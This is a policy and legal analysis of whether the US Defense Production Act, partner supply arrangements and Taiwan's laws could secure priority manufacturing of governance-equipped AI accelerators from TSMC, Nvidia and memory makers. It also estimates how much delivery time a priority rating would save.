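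The test has two steps. A court first asks whether Congress "affirmatively and unmistakably" applied the provision to foreign conduct. If it did, the provision applies abroad. If it didn't, the court identifies the provision's focus, meaning what Congress was trying to regulate or protect, and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States.

*RJR Nabisco* shows what can satisfy the first step. The European Community sued an American tobacco company under RICO, an organised-crime law that relies on a list of other crimes. The Court held that RICO could cover a listed crime committed abroad if the law defining that crime covered conduct abroad, according to SCOTUSblog's *RJR Nabisco, Inc. v. The European Community* (2016). By four votes to three, it also held that private plaintiffs had to prove an injury inside the United States. The law review article *RJR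 Nabisco and the Runaway Canon* criticises the majority for rejecting several signs that Congress wanted private lawsuits to reach further, and so making it harder for Congress to extend a law abroad.

The Defense Production Act would probably fail this first step. The government's best argument is that the President may require "any person" he finds capable of the work to accept an order, and TSMC is obviously capable. However, the Supreme Court held in *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013) that general words like "any" don't overcome the presumption against applying U.S. law abroad. The Act's definition of national defense does mention assistance to "any foreign nation", but that phrase describes whom an order may help and gives no power over foreign factories. Congress has also provided for foreign companies explicitly when it wanted to. In 2023 it let businesses in Britain and Australia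 receive money under Title III, the financing part of the Act, but added nothing similar to Title I.

The second step decided the U.S. Supreme Court case *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023). Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for construction equipment, had won about $96 million from foreign companies that used its trademarks. The companies made their products in Europe and sold most of them abroad, though some eventually went to American customers, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Holds that Trademark Statute Applies Only to Domestic Conduct*. All nine justices agreed that the trademark law didn't cover every one of these sales, but they split five to four on the reasoning.

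In *Abitron*, the federal government argued that the trademark law focuses on consumer confusion, so it could cover a foreign sale that was likely to confuse people in the United States. The government could similarly argue that the Defense Production Act focuses on American national defense, which suffers at home when a packaging plant in Taiwan delivers chips late. Four justices favoured an approach closer to this, but the majority ruled that the location of the relevant *conduct* decides whether a law is being applied domestically. Section 101 regulates the acceptance and performance of contracts, and performing a contract with that plant means running wafers through a packaging line in Taiwan.

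### TSMC's business in the United States

The government has a better argument based on TSMC's presence in the United States. TSMC has its Arizona subsidiary and a sales office in San Jose, California, and its shares trade in New York. In 2025, about three quarters of its revenue came from customers based in North America. The designer could send its rated order to the San Jose office. The Act requires companies to accept rated orders as well as perform them, so the government could argue that at least the acceptance takes place in California.

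The government needs the chips packaged, and the San Jose office has no packaging line. Even if the Act binds the office, the office could reply that it doesn't do packaging, or accept the order for whatever date its parent in Taiwan offers. A court is also unlikely to hold that a signature in California brings a Taiwanese factory under American law. In *Abitron*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated its earlier warning that the presumption against extraterritoriality would mean nothing if any domestic conduct could defeat it. Having American customers doesn't change this much, since some of the products in *Abitron* also reached American customers.

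A court's jurisdiction over a company is different from the reach of a law, and this argument seems plausible partly because the two are easy to confuse. Jurisdiction determines whether a company has to answer a lawsuit in that court. TSMC's American subsidiaries and sales help establish jurisdiction, but not for every kind of claim. In *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a German carmaker's large sales through an American subsidiary didn't let people sue it in California over events in Argentina. A claim connected to TSMC's American business is much easier to bring. In 2019, for example, the American foundry GlobalFoundries sued TSMC for patent infringement in American courts, and the two companies settled within about two months.

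GlobalFoundries could sue under patent law because it forbids importing infringing chips into the United States, which is domestic conduct. The Defense Production Act doesn't forbid a foreign plant from serving its customers in the order it chooses, so a judge could have jurisdiction over TSMC and still dismiss the government's case. For the same reason, the government couldn't fine the Arizona subsidiary for what its parent did in Taiwan.

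Micron is a harder case because it is an American company that makes its HBM dies abroad. A rated order sent to its Idaho headquarters would bind the company, and because Micron supplies HBM, it would have no obvious ground for refusing. Its foreign subsidiaries wouldn't have to follow the rating, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, but Micron owns them and can tell them which wafers to run first. The government could argue that the parent's duty to fill the order includes using that control. Micron would cite the bureau's view that rescheduling a foreign plant is a business decision. That view favours Micron, but it concerns the subsidiary's duties and doesn't settle the parent's. If the government won, it would have a legal claim on some HBM several years before American plants can make any in volume.

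Congress could resolve the question by amending the Act to cover foreign plants. A different law already applies American export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. The law review article *Out of Control* argues that several of these rules probably violate international law, or soon will. An amended Act would face the same objection, and Taiwan could order TSMC not to comply.

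### Security of Supply Arrangements

Under Security of Supply Arrangements, the Pentagon can ask companies in a partner country to put its defense orders first, and the partner government can ask the same of US companies. Congressional Research Service's *Security of Supply Arrangements (SOSAs)* (2021) describes the arrangements as non-binding. The Netherlands signed one in 1978 and Sweden in 1987, but most are recent. Germany became the nineteenth partner, counting Canada, according to Kaiserslautern American's *DOD, German Ministry of Defence enter into security of supply arrangement*. Canada's version is a separate memorandum with the Commerce Department.

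Some partner governments also have a code of conduct that companies can sign. In announcing Estonia's arrangement, the Department of Defense said that Estonian firms "will voluntarily agree to make every reasonable effort" to give American orders priority. About 60 Italian defense companies have signed Italy's code, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DOD Finds Top-Notch, Reliable Defense Partner, Supplier in Italy*. Signing is good advertising for a weapons maker that wants more American contracts, and the department, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, suggests that firms use it that way. A memory maker that has already sold all its output has less to gain from signing.

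An American buyer can also ask for help with a company that hasn't signed the code. The Pentagon then asks the other country's defense ministry to approach the company, and the ministry asks it to join the code or otherwise give the order priority, but the company can refuse. The Congressional Research Service warns that a foreign company might accept priority for its own purchases in the United States and later fail to give American orders priority in return. It suggests that Congress could discourage this, for example by temporarily suspending a country's arrangement.

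These arrangements cover only the Pentagon's own contracts and the orders placed to fill them. A civilian verification agency that bought governance-equipped chips under its own rating couldn't rely on them, and neither could a private data-center operator. Either would probably need the Pentagon to buy the chips, and the Pentagon would need a programme that justified the purchase.

The Department of War's list of partners, as of March 2026, includes three of the four places that matter most for AI chips.

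| Place | What the example order needs from it | Arrangement with the Pentagon | Code of conduct on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | CoWoS packaging; 3nm and 2nm wafers; some of Micron's HBM | No | No |
| South Korea | HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung | Yes | No |
| Japan | Substrates and the insulating film for them; some of Micron's HBM | Yes | No |
| Netherlands | Parts and service for ASML's lithography machines | Yes | Yes |

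South Korea's arrangement could be the most useful of these, because the example order needs about 800,000 HBM stacks. Whether SK Hynix agreed to supply them would depend heavily on who designed the chip. If Nvidia did, SK Hynix could use stacks already committed to Nvidia, without taking any from other customers. If a smaller designer did, SK Hynix would have to take memory from another customer, possibly Nvidia, and would have no protection under American law if that customer brought a claim.

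The Dutch arrangement would help mainly with repairs. ASML's newest machines take many months to build and install, so prioritizing an order for one wouldn't help an agency that wants chips within six months. A spare part or a visiting engineer could restart a stopped production line, including the one in Arizona, in days.

A partner government can compel companies to act, not just pass on a request, if its own law allows. In September 2025 the Dutch economics minister used the 1952 Goods Availability Act to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. The minister feared that the company's chips might become unavailable in an emergency. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, carmakers began to run short of parts, and the minister suspended the order in November. Even with this power, the Dutch government would be very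 unlikely to risk a similar dispute to help an American agency get its chips a few months sooner.

### Could Taiwan sign an arrangement?

The United States ended diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1979, when it recognised the government in Beijing. The American Institute in Taiwan, a nonprofit corporation funded by the US government, has since done most of the work of an embassy. Taiwan has a similar office in Washington. The Pentagon normally signs a supply arrangement with a foreign defense ministry, under a joint declaration of principles. If it signed one with Taiwan's ministry, Beijing would treat that as a step towards official military ties.

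The two offices could sign instead. They already sign agreements for their governments, including a trade agreement in June 2023. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 provides that American laws referring to foreign nations also apply to Taiwan, so the Defense Production Act's reference to "any foreign nation" includes it. Because supply arrangements are not binding, an agreement between the unofficial offices would be about as strong as one between ministries.

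The bigger difference would be that Taiwan's economics ministry would approach TSMC, instead of a defense ministry as under the existing arrangements. The economics ministry would have more influence because it regularly deals with TSMC on electricity, water and land. The government's National Development Fund also owns about 6% of TSMC and has a seat on its board, which is enough for TSMC to listen to the government's requests but not enough for the government to control production schedules.

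Taiwan received a similar request in January 2021, when the United States, Germany and Japan asked for help because carmakers were closing factories for lack of chips. The economics ministry met TSMC and other foundries, and TSMC promised to favour car chips if it could find extra capacity. It planned to make 60% more microcontrollers, a common type of car chip, in 2021 than in 2020. This informal approach worked reasonably well, but TSMC hadn't promised to take capacity from other customers. It would need to do so for an order of AI accelerators in late 2026, because its CoWoS packaging lines are already full.

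Beijing's possible reaction could also make TSMC reluctant to promise publicly to favour the Pentagon. China has repeatedly imposed sanctions on American weapons companies for selling arms to Taiwan, and such a promise would make TSMC, which has a plant in Nanjing and customers across China, an easier target. A private understanding would be safer for the company, but it would be harder for an agency to rely on when setting a delivery date.

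### What Taiwan's government could require or block

Taiwan's government can take over production in an emergency. In early 2020, it banned exports of face masks and requisitioned the entire output of Taiwanese mask factories to fight COVID-19. Its defense mobilisation law lets it requisition goods and factories when war has broken out or is close. The President can also issue emergency decrees to deal with an imminent danger or a serious economic crisis, but must send each one to the legislature for approval within ten days.

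These powers exist to protect Taiwan's own people, and a shortage of accelerators at an American agency would hardly count as a Taiwanese emergency. Taiwan's government would probably need a new law to force TSMC to put American orders first in peacetime. Opposition parties have held a majority in the legislature since 2024, so the government couldn't be sure of passing one. TSMC's other customers would also object, because they chose a foundry that claims to treat them fairly.

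Supply contracts commonly excuse delays caused by government orders that the supplier must obey. If Taiwan's government ordered TSMC to reschedule its packaging lines, TSMC would have a much better defense against a claim from AMD than if it had done so voluntarily. Taiwan's legislature could therefore give TSMC roughly the protection that the Defense Production Act gives plants in the United States.

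Taiwan's government could more easily block an American priority. The Foreign Trade Act lets it suspend exports of particular goods when national security is at risk or a product is in serious shortage, and advanced chips are already subject to export licensing. In September 2025 Taiwan announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, in a dispute over the location of its representative office there, but suspended the restrictions within days. It would have far more to lose in a dispute with the United States, which supplies most of its weapons. The government is more likely to quietly persuade TSMC to refuse the priority than to stop a shipment.

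Taiwan's government has opposed moving too much advanced production abroad. In October 2025 Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's chief trade negotiator, rejected an American proposal to split production evenly between Taiwan and the United States. In February 2026 she called an American target of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip capacity "impossible". Taiwan also requires approval for large investments abroad, and it doesn't let TSMC use its newest processes abroad until their successors are in production at home. Many Taiwanese think the island is safer if the rest of the world depends on its factories.

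Taiwan still need not oppose priority for American orders, since the accelerators would come from Taiwanese plants as before and only the sequence of deliveries would change. Taiwan's government might prefer a supply arrangement to more American demands for new factories in Arizona, because it would make the Pentagon more dependent on production in Taiwan. The US government might not want one for the same reason. Many American officials see reliance on factories so close to China as the main danger, and a better place in TSMC's queue wouldn't help if a blockade stopped the chips from leaving.

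## Could Nvidia or another US designer be required to use its own foundry capacity?

The US government may be able to get chips from TSMC's Taiwanese plants indirectly, through an American customer that has already reserved capacity there. Nvidia is based in California, so the DPA applies to it, though not to those plants. If Nvidia accepted a rated order for governance-equipped chips, it might have to use production slots it had meant for other products. This argument is plausible, but no known court ruling or Commerce decision addresses it.

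### How the indirect route would work

For the example order of 100,000 accelerators, the route has four steps:

1. The agency places a DO-rated order with Nvidia, for delivery over six months.
2. Nvidia finds that it can meet the dates only by making fewer of its other accelerators.
3. It tells TSMC, in an ordinary unrated order, to make the governance-equipped chip in some of the slots it has reserved.
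4. TSMC makes the chips as it would any Nvidia product, and some of Nvidia's other customers wait longer.

TSMC has no legal duty at any step, but it also has little reason to object. It would sell about the same number of wafers to the same customer, and it wouldn't risk a claim for damages by delaying AMD or anyone else. The delays would fall on Nvidia's own customers, and the Act would protect Nvidia against their claims for damages.

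### What the designers have reserved

Nvidia reported $279 billion of commitments to buy supply and capacity in advance in its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026, up from $119 billion three months earlier. *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (Schilling) puts these commitments at $390 billion by November. Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, gives a larger total of $540 billion, which also counts commitments to customers.

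Of the $279 billion, $92 billion fell in the rest of the fiscal year ending in January 2027, $87 billion in the next year, $88 billion in the year after that, and only $12 billion later. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in November that the supply agreements run through the end of the decade (Kerravala 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

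These totals are a poor guide to how many wafers Nvidia has reserved. The $279 billion came mainly from long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to a Korean-language report by 정 (2026), *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"*. Those contracts still help the indirect route, because memory is one of the inputs an American rating can't secure directly.

Nvidia's suppliers are also building capacity specifically for it. Nvidia announced in November that the Taiwanese company Kinsus plans to expand the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Production should begin in the second half of 2027 and reach the target in the third quarter of 2028. A smaller designer with a rated order would have no claim on those substrates.

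The example order would use a small part of what Nvidia has committed to buy. At the assumed price of $30,000 each, the accelerators would sell for $3 billion. Nvidia reported a gross margin of about 75% for the quarter to 25 October, so the inputs would cost it roughly $750 million. That is less than 2% of half a year's commitments for fiscal 2028, as of July.

Nvidia probably couldn't fill the government's order from spare capacity. In August it called its forecast of about 70% revenue growth in fiscal 2028 "a supply-constrained outlook", according to the transcript in StatementDog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. It has since raised the forecast to about 75%, but a company whose growth is limited by supply would have to fill the order with chips meant for other customers.

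### When a slot can change product

Nvidia can use a reserved slot for a different chip only if several things match:

- **The process.** A slot on TSMC's 4nm line can't make a 3nm chip.
- **The stage of production.** Nvidia has to make the change before the wafer starts.
- **The masks.** TSMC needs a finished set for the new chip, so a design with on-die governance logic can't use the slot until its masks exist.
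- **The packaging.** The new chip should use the same CoWoS method and a similar package size, and TSMC must have qualified it on the line.
- **The memory.** Nvidia's GB300 uses HBM3E, while its newer Rubin design uses HBM4, which has a wider connection. Stacks bought for one don't fit the other.

Nvidia is now moving from the GB300 to its Vera Rubin systems, which began volume shipments in the quarter to October and use TSMC's 5nm and 3nm processes as well as CoWoS packaging. Nvidia should therefore need fewer 4nm wafers, so it could fairly easily find wafers for a governance-equipped chip based on the GB300. Packaging would be harder to find, because both generations need CoWoS and each governance-equipped chip could take the place of a Rubin. A governance-equipped chip based on Rubin would compete with Nvidia's newest product for wafers, memory and packaging.

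The easiest chip to substitute would be one that Nvidia already makes. If Nvidia put the security blocks in every chip of a generation and left them switched off for ordinary customers, a government order would need no separate wafers. Petrie estimates that the blocks would use less than 0.5% of the transistors, which suggests that the extra silicon would be cheap. But Nvidia would have to agree to this when it designed the chip, and its customers might not like buying accelerators with a dormant off-switch.

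Foundry contracts are mostly secret, so outsiders can't tell how freely a customer may swap one product for another. The best public evidence is Nvidia's July filing, which describes its supply commitments as covering "current and future product architectures". This suggests that not all of them are tied to particular chips. It also states that Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust some agreements, though not necessarily all, before it places firm orders, possibly at extra cost. The filing doesn't separate wafers from memory or packaging.

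An older contract between AMD and GlobalFoundries supports the same conclusion. In 2021 AMD agreed to buy about $2.1 billion of wafers from 2022 to 2025, in return for a guaranteed minimum capacity each year. AMD's public summary of the contract specified 12nm and 14nm wafers but not which chips would be made on them. TSMC's contracts may work differently, especially now that its customers are competing for capacity.

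Foundry capacity can be switched to another chip quickly, but much of what a designer has bought for one chip may be useless for another. Nvidia had this problem with the H20, a chip it designed for the Chinese market. When the US government began requiring export licences for it in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations (Game Industry Library, *nvidia 10 q q3 fy2025 november 2025*, 2025). Nvidia had expected to lose $5.5 billion but managed to reuse some of the materials. That July its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said TSMC had already moved the H20's production lines to other customers' chips. A designer that stops using a production slot before its new chip is ready could therefore also lose the slot.

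### How much of Nvidia's capacity the order would take

Nvidia doesn't publish how many wafers it buys, so any estimate of its share is rough. In July 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would use about 60% of the world's CoWoS wafers in 2026, Broadcom 15% and AMD 11%. The table applies those shares to Mizuho's forecast of 140,000 wafers a month at TSMC. The table also assumes 15 finished accelerators per packaging wafer, so the example order needs about 1,100 wafers a month.

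| Designer | Estimated CoWoS wafers a month | Share the example order would take |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 84,000 | 1.3% |
| Broadcom | 21,000 | 5% |
| AMD | 15,400 | 7% |

Revenue gives a second estimate for Nvidia. Its data-center business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter to October. If two thirds of that came from accelerators at $30,000 each, Nvidia sold about 800,000 a month. The example order, at nearly 17,000 a month, would be 2.1% of those monthly sales.

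The same percentages apply to processor wafers if all of Nvidia's accelerators resemble the one in the example. At 21 accelerators per wafer, Nvidia would use between 38,000 and 60,000 wafers a month, and the order would need 800.

The share rises sharply if only one generation's slots are suitable. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter to October, according to Shilov. On the same assumptions, that is about 150,000 accelerators a month, so an order based on Rubin would have taken 11% of them. That share should fall quickly as Nvidia makes more Rubin chips.

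The change could be much more noticeable for a single customer. Nvidia (2026) announced on its August earnings call that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is deploying another 2 million GPUs over about two years. That averages 83,000 a month. If Nvidia took the whole example order out of AWS's deliveries, AWS would receive a fifth fewer GPUs for six months.

### Does the duty to schedule cover foreign capacity?

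The scheduling rule expressly includes buying the production items a rated order needs, but it doesn't specify whether the company must redirect items it has already arranged to buy abroad. That probably depends on what Nvidia has and where Nvidia has it.

| What Nvidia could use | Would a rated order require it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Matching accelerators in the United States, promised to unrated customers | Yes, if needed to meet the date | Settled: the regulation covers goods ready for delivery |
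| Slots at TSMC's Arizona fab | Yes, if needed to meet the date | Settled: the rating also binds the fab |
| Matching accelerators that Nvidia owns in Taiwan | Probably | Inference: Nvidia decides in California who receives them |
| Wafer and packaging slots in Taiwan that TSMC hasn't started to fill | Possibly | Inference: both sides have good arguments |
| Slots in Taiwan, used for another designer's chip | Probably not | Inference: Nvidia doesn't sell that service |

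The dispute over unstarted slots would probably begin with the delivery date. Suppose a rated order asked for delivery in six months, and Nvidia replied that its packaging capacity was fully committed and that it could deliver in 14 months at the earliest. An American factory would have to calculate its earliest date by assuming that it would delay unrated orders to make room for the rated one. If the same assumption applies to Nvidia's slots in Taiwan, the 14-month date is wrong, because Nvidia could deliver in six months by redirecting one or two per cent of its packaging capacity.

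The government would argue that everything it wants Nvidia to do happens in California, where Nvidia accepts the order, decides what to buy, and chooses which customers to serve first. This fits the approach in *Abitron*, where the Supreme Court looked at the location of the relevant conduct. The government's case is also stronger against Nvidia than against Micron, because Nvidia would only have to change its purchases, while Micron would have to reschedule its own foreign factories. And if the priority rules didn't cover foreign purchases, a designer without a factory could accept a rated order and then put it last.

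Nvidia would reply that the regulation covers only transactions in the United States, and a wafer order to TSMC is a transaction with a Taiwanese company. When a company needs foreign parts for a rated order, the Bureau of Industry and Security directs it to the Pentagon's supply arrangements or, for Canada, to Commerce. The bureau doesn't tell the company to give up parts it has already ordered for other customers. Wilful violation of the rules is a crime, and courts tend to read unclear criminal rules in the defendant's favour.

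The government's argument seems somewhat stronger, because the regulation mentions purchasing and Nvidia's own decisions are domestic. But an agency shouldn't plan a six-month programme that depends on that argument succeeding. Commerce could reduce the uncertainty by amending the regulation or by issuing a directive that set the number of governance-equipped chips Nvidia must order. Either would put the duty on Nvidia alone, so American law wouldn't have to apply to TSMC.

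Even with a clear rule, the designer could refuse orders for chips with on-die governance logic because it doesn't sell them. The indirect route therefore best suits a separate guarantee processor, which needs only standard accelerators from Nvidia.

A designer could also sign its foundry contracts through a foreign subsidiary. As with Micron's foreign plants, it is unresolved whether the American parent would have to use its control over the subsidiary.

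Commerce would need to see a designer's contracts to know what it could deliver. It can demand a company's records, and the Act forbids it to publish them unless the President determines that withholding them would be contrary to the national defense. So Nvidia couldn't refuse a request just because its agreement with TSMC is confidential. If Nvidia accepted a rated order and later found that it had packaging capacity for only half the chips, it would still have to deliver that half.

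### Chips for Google and Amazon

Nvidia, an American company, owns the designs of its accelerators and holds the reserved foundry capacity to make them. For cloud companies' custom chips, the design and the capacity often belong to different companies. Google designs its TPU accelerators with help from Broadcom, which arranges much of the manufacturing and sells Google the chips. An agency that wanted a governance-equipped TPU would therefore need both Google's design and Broadcom's reserved capacity.

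If Google accepted a rated order, it would have to pass the rating on to Broadcom, which is also in California. Broadcom would then face the same question as Nvidia about its capacity in Taiwan. The agency could instead order from Broadcom directly. Broadcom would struggle to claim that it supplies TPUs only to Google, because it disclosed in December 2025 that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of TPU systems from it. Broadcom would presumably still need Google's permission to use the design.

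Google also works with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, on some versions of the TPU. If MediaTek held the TSMC slots for one of these, the rating would stop being binding before it reached TSMC. Amazon's case also depends on the chip. Amazon would be in much the same position as Nvidia for any slots that its own chip unit, Annapurna, holds at TSMC. But Amazon has also used Alchip, a Taiwanese design-services company, and a rating wouldn't bind Alchip's plants or offices in Taiwan.

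The indirect route is least useful to a small American designer that is willing to build governance-equipped chips but has no slots in Taiwan to redirect. A rated order would require the designer to put the government's order ahead of its others, but it would still have to find packaging in Taiwan as an ordinary customer. It couldn't use its rating to take Nvidia's slots, because Nvidia holds those under its own contract with TSMC.

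## How much time would a priority rating save?

A priority rating would shorten only the time a new chip spends waiting for a place on a production line, not the time needed to design and build it. Nobody has yet designed a governance-equipped accelerator of the stronger kind, so most of the time ahead would go to designing and building one. A separate secure processor would take roughly two to three years, and new logic on the accelerator's own die would take roughly three to five.

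A rating would probably save a month or two on the separate processor. It could save up to 11 months on the accelerator, but only if packaging and memory got priority as well as wafers. Most packaging and memory come from Asia, where a rating has no legal force.

### How long each stage takes

Chip companies rarely publish their schedules, so most of the figures in the table are estimates, which assume an experienced team that finds no serious flaw. The manufacturing figures are firmer. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association put wafer processing at about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, with about six more weeks for packaging and testing. The right-hand design is an existing accelerator with security blocks added.

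| Stage (months) | Separate processor, 12nm or 14nm | New logic on the die, 4nm | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2–3 | 3–6 | Estimate |
| Design and verification | 6–10 | 12–18 | Estimate |
| Mask making | 1 | 1–2 | Estimate |
| Trial wafers | 2–3 | 3–5 | Industry figures, rounded |
| Trial packaging | 1 | 1–2 | Industry figures, rounded |
| Testing | 1–2 | 2–4 | Estimate |
| Security evaluation | 3–4 | 4–8 | Estimate |
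| First production wafers | 2–3 | 3–5 | Industry figures, rounded |
| Packaging and final testing | 1 | 1–2 | Industry figures, rounded |
| Volume increase and deliveries | 6 | 6 | The example order's own schedule |
| **Total working time** | **25–34** | **36–58** | |

Verification means simulating the chip in software to find mistakes before anyone pays for masks. It usually takes longer than drawing the circuits. Engineers increasingly use AI tools for parts of this work, so the design estimate is the most likely to be too long.

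In the security evaluation, outside specialists try to break the finished chip. A treaty could make this stage take much longer than the table's range. Petrie and colleagues want the FlexHEG design to be fully open source and every party to be satisfied that the supply chain for the processors and enclosures is secure. A priority rating on an American purchase order wouldn't speed up a foreign government's inspections.

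Scher and Thiergart thought that one version of FlexHEG could likely be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. That is close to the table's total of 16 to 24 months for the separate processor through the end of security evaluation. But they wrote that in November 2024, and two years later developers still have only partial prototypes, so an agency starting now should probably count the full two years from today.

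TSMC's C.C. Wei gave the other estimate in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He said customers need two to three years to prepare a product on an advanced process, then one to two years to raise production. That makes three to five years, about the same as the on-die total. But Wei was describing customers who adopt a new process, so his figures may be too long for a designer that already makes accelerators at 4nm.

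Foundries sell expedited lots, which skip the queues between machines and can take several weeks off wafer processing, but only for small batches such as a trial run. A late design change can add more time than a rating saves, because repeating the masks, trial wafers, packaging and testing would take another 7 to 13 months for the on-die version.

### The queues in late 2026

TSMC doesn't publish a waiting time for wafers. In October it told investors that supply would be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to the Korean-language report *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026). It expects to start volume production at a new 3nm fab in Tainan in the first half of 2027 and at another in the first half of 2028, and to more than double its 2nm capacity during 2027, according to a Chinese transcript of the October call published on Wallstreetcn.

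Any fab beyond those would come too late to help. In April, Wei said that a fab takes two to three years to build and then more time to increase its output, according to MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*.

Wafers at 4nm may be easier to get than 3nm ones, because Nvidia is moving its newest products to 3nm. But TSMC said in July that it was converting 5nm tools in Taiwan to 3nm, which could reduce the supply of 4nm wafers because 4nm belongs to the same process family as 5nm. A reasonable guess is that a new customer would wait six months for 4nm wafers, but the wait could be several months shorter or longer.

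Packaging is probably worse. Wei told analysts on the same July call that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". TSMC plans to reach 260,000 CoWoS wafers a month by 2028, double the estimated 130,000 at the end of 2026, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

If TSMC ordered a new packaging line today, the equipment would take about eight months to arrive and perhaps four more to install and qualify. So 12 months is a plausible wait for a newcomer, provided existing customers haven't already claimed the new line.

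Memory is the only one of the three with anything like a public timetable. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had allocated all of their 2027 HBM and other DRAM by early August 2026, according to 鲍's Chinese-language article *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”*. Suppliers divide up the next year's output mainly in July and August. Some buyers didn't know this, and those who did kept quiet to avoid sharing the supply with more buyers. Even so, buyers typically got only 60% to 70% of what they wanted.

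That article relays reporting by the trade publication DIGITIMES, which was slightly more cautious itself. The summary of *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) describes much of the negotiation as complete. If the article's stronger claim is right, a newcomer asking for HBM in early December 2026 would get none before January 2028, a wait of about 13 months.

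The wait for memory could be much longer. SK Hynix has sold out through 2029, according to *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030* (Schoon, 2026). But *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that long-term agreements cover only a little over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. If all three makers had nothing left until 2030, a newcomer would wait three years for its memory, and the other two queues would hardly matter.

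### Why priority for wafers alone may save nothing

A packaging plant can't start on an accelerator until it has the processor dies, the memory and a free slot on its line. The first finished accelerators therefore arrive at:

*the latest of (wafer wait + wafer processing), packaging wait and HBM wait, plus packaging and testing time*

Suppose a small designer has a governance-equipped accelerator designed and tested in December 2026, with masks ready but no reserved capacity. The designer waits six months for wafers, which then take four months to process. It waits 12 months for a packaging slot and 13 for HBM, and packaging and testing take a month and a half. The table shows what happens if some of these inputs get immediate priority.

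| Inputs with priority | Dies ready (month) | Packaging slot (month) | HBM ready (month) | First accelerators (month) | Saving (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | 13 | 14.5 | – |
| Wafers | 4 | 12 | 13 | 14.5 | 0 |
| Wafers and packaging | 4 | 0 | 13 | 14.5 | 0 |
| Wafers and HBM | 4 | 12 | 0 | 13.5 | 1 |
| Packaging and HBM | 10 | 0 | 0 | 11.5 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 | 9 |

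The second row shows roughly what a rated order could achieve in December 2026 with wafers from TSMC's Arizona fab. The dies would be ready six months sooner but would then sit in storage for nine months. Sending them to Intel's packaging plant in New Mexico wouldn't help until the memory arrived.

Priority for wafers becomes valuable once the designer has secured packaging and HBM. It then cuts the wait from 11.5 months to 5.5.

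Getting all three is difficult because memory takes so long to make. TrendForce estimated in 2024 that an HBM stack takes more than two quarters from the first wafer to the finished part. Even with priority, the dies would therefore have to wait for newly made memory, and the last row of the table is possible only with stacks already made for another buyer.

Nvidia is the most likely source of such stacks. But a governance-equipped chip from Nvidia could use capacity the company already holds, so it wouldn't face the 14.5-month wait. A rating would save only the time Nvidia would otherwise have made the government wait.

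### Two timelines for the example order

The next table covers the period from December 2026, with no work yet done, to delivery of the last of 100,000 units. It assumes that the designer orders production capacity only after the chip has passed its security evaluation, and that memory will still be the scarcest input for an accelerator then.

| Months | Separate processor | New logic on the die |
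|---|---|---|
| Work before the production order | 16–24 | 26–45 |
| Wait for capacity without a rating | 1–3 | 2–12 |
| Wait if only the wafers get priority | 0–1 | 2–12 |
| Wait if every scarce input gets priority | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Production and delivery | 9–10 | 10–13 |
| **Total without a rating** | **26–37** | **38–70** |
| **Total with priority for wafers only** | **25–35** | **38–70** |
| **Total with priority for every scarce input** | **25–35** | **36–59** |

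The on-die wait depends on when the designer asks for HBM, because memory makers divide up each year's output the year before. A designer that asks at the start of July, just before they do this, waits six months, until January. One that asks at the start of September has missed the window and waits 16 months. The wafers need about four months of processing anyway, so the net delay is between two and 12 months. Even with a rating, the designer would wait up to a month while the supplier answers the order and finishes wafers already on the line.

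The separate processor would spend little time waiting for manufacturing capacity. With a die of 100 square millimetres, about 640 would fit on a wafer, and if 80% of them were usable, the whole order would need only about 200 wafers. Older processes also have more spare capacity. Wei said in July that demand for them was weak outside a few products such as power-management chips and image sensors.

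The one-to-three-month wait is only an estimate. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that shortages at TSMC were pushing work to other foundries, which could include those running 12nm and 14nm lines.

Each separate processor also needs an accelerator to guard, but the agency would have well over a year to obtain those while engineers designed the processor. It could also fit the processors to accelerators already in data centers. If new accelerators would sit in a warehouse until the processors were ready, using a rating to get them early would be pointless and would probably violate the rule against ordering goods sooner than needed.

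The six-month delivery period is the agency's choice. A foundry could make 200 wafers in a few batches, so the separate processors could all arrive within a month or two if technicians could install them that fast. A rating could justify a shorter delivery period for the accelerators if the programme needed one, but that would displace more of other customers' orders each month.

### When a rating helps most

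A rating helps most when the buyer has a finished, tested design and the market is sold out. In the December 2026 example, priority for every input saves nine of the 14.5 months needed to get the first accelerators, or about 60%. The agency would save less time if it still had to obtain the written determination and Commerce's permission.

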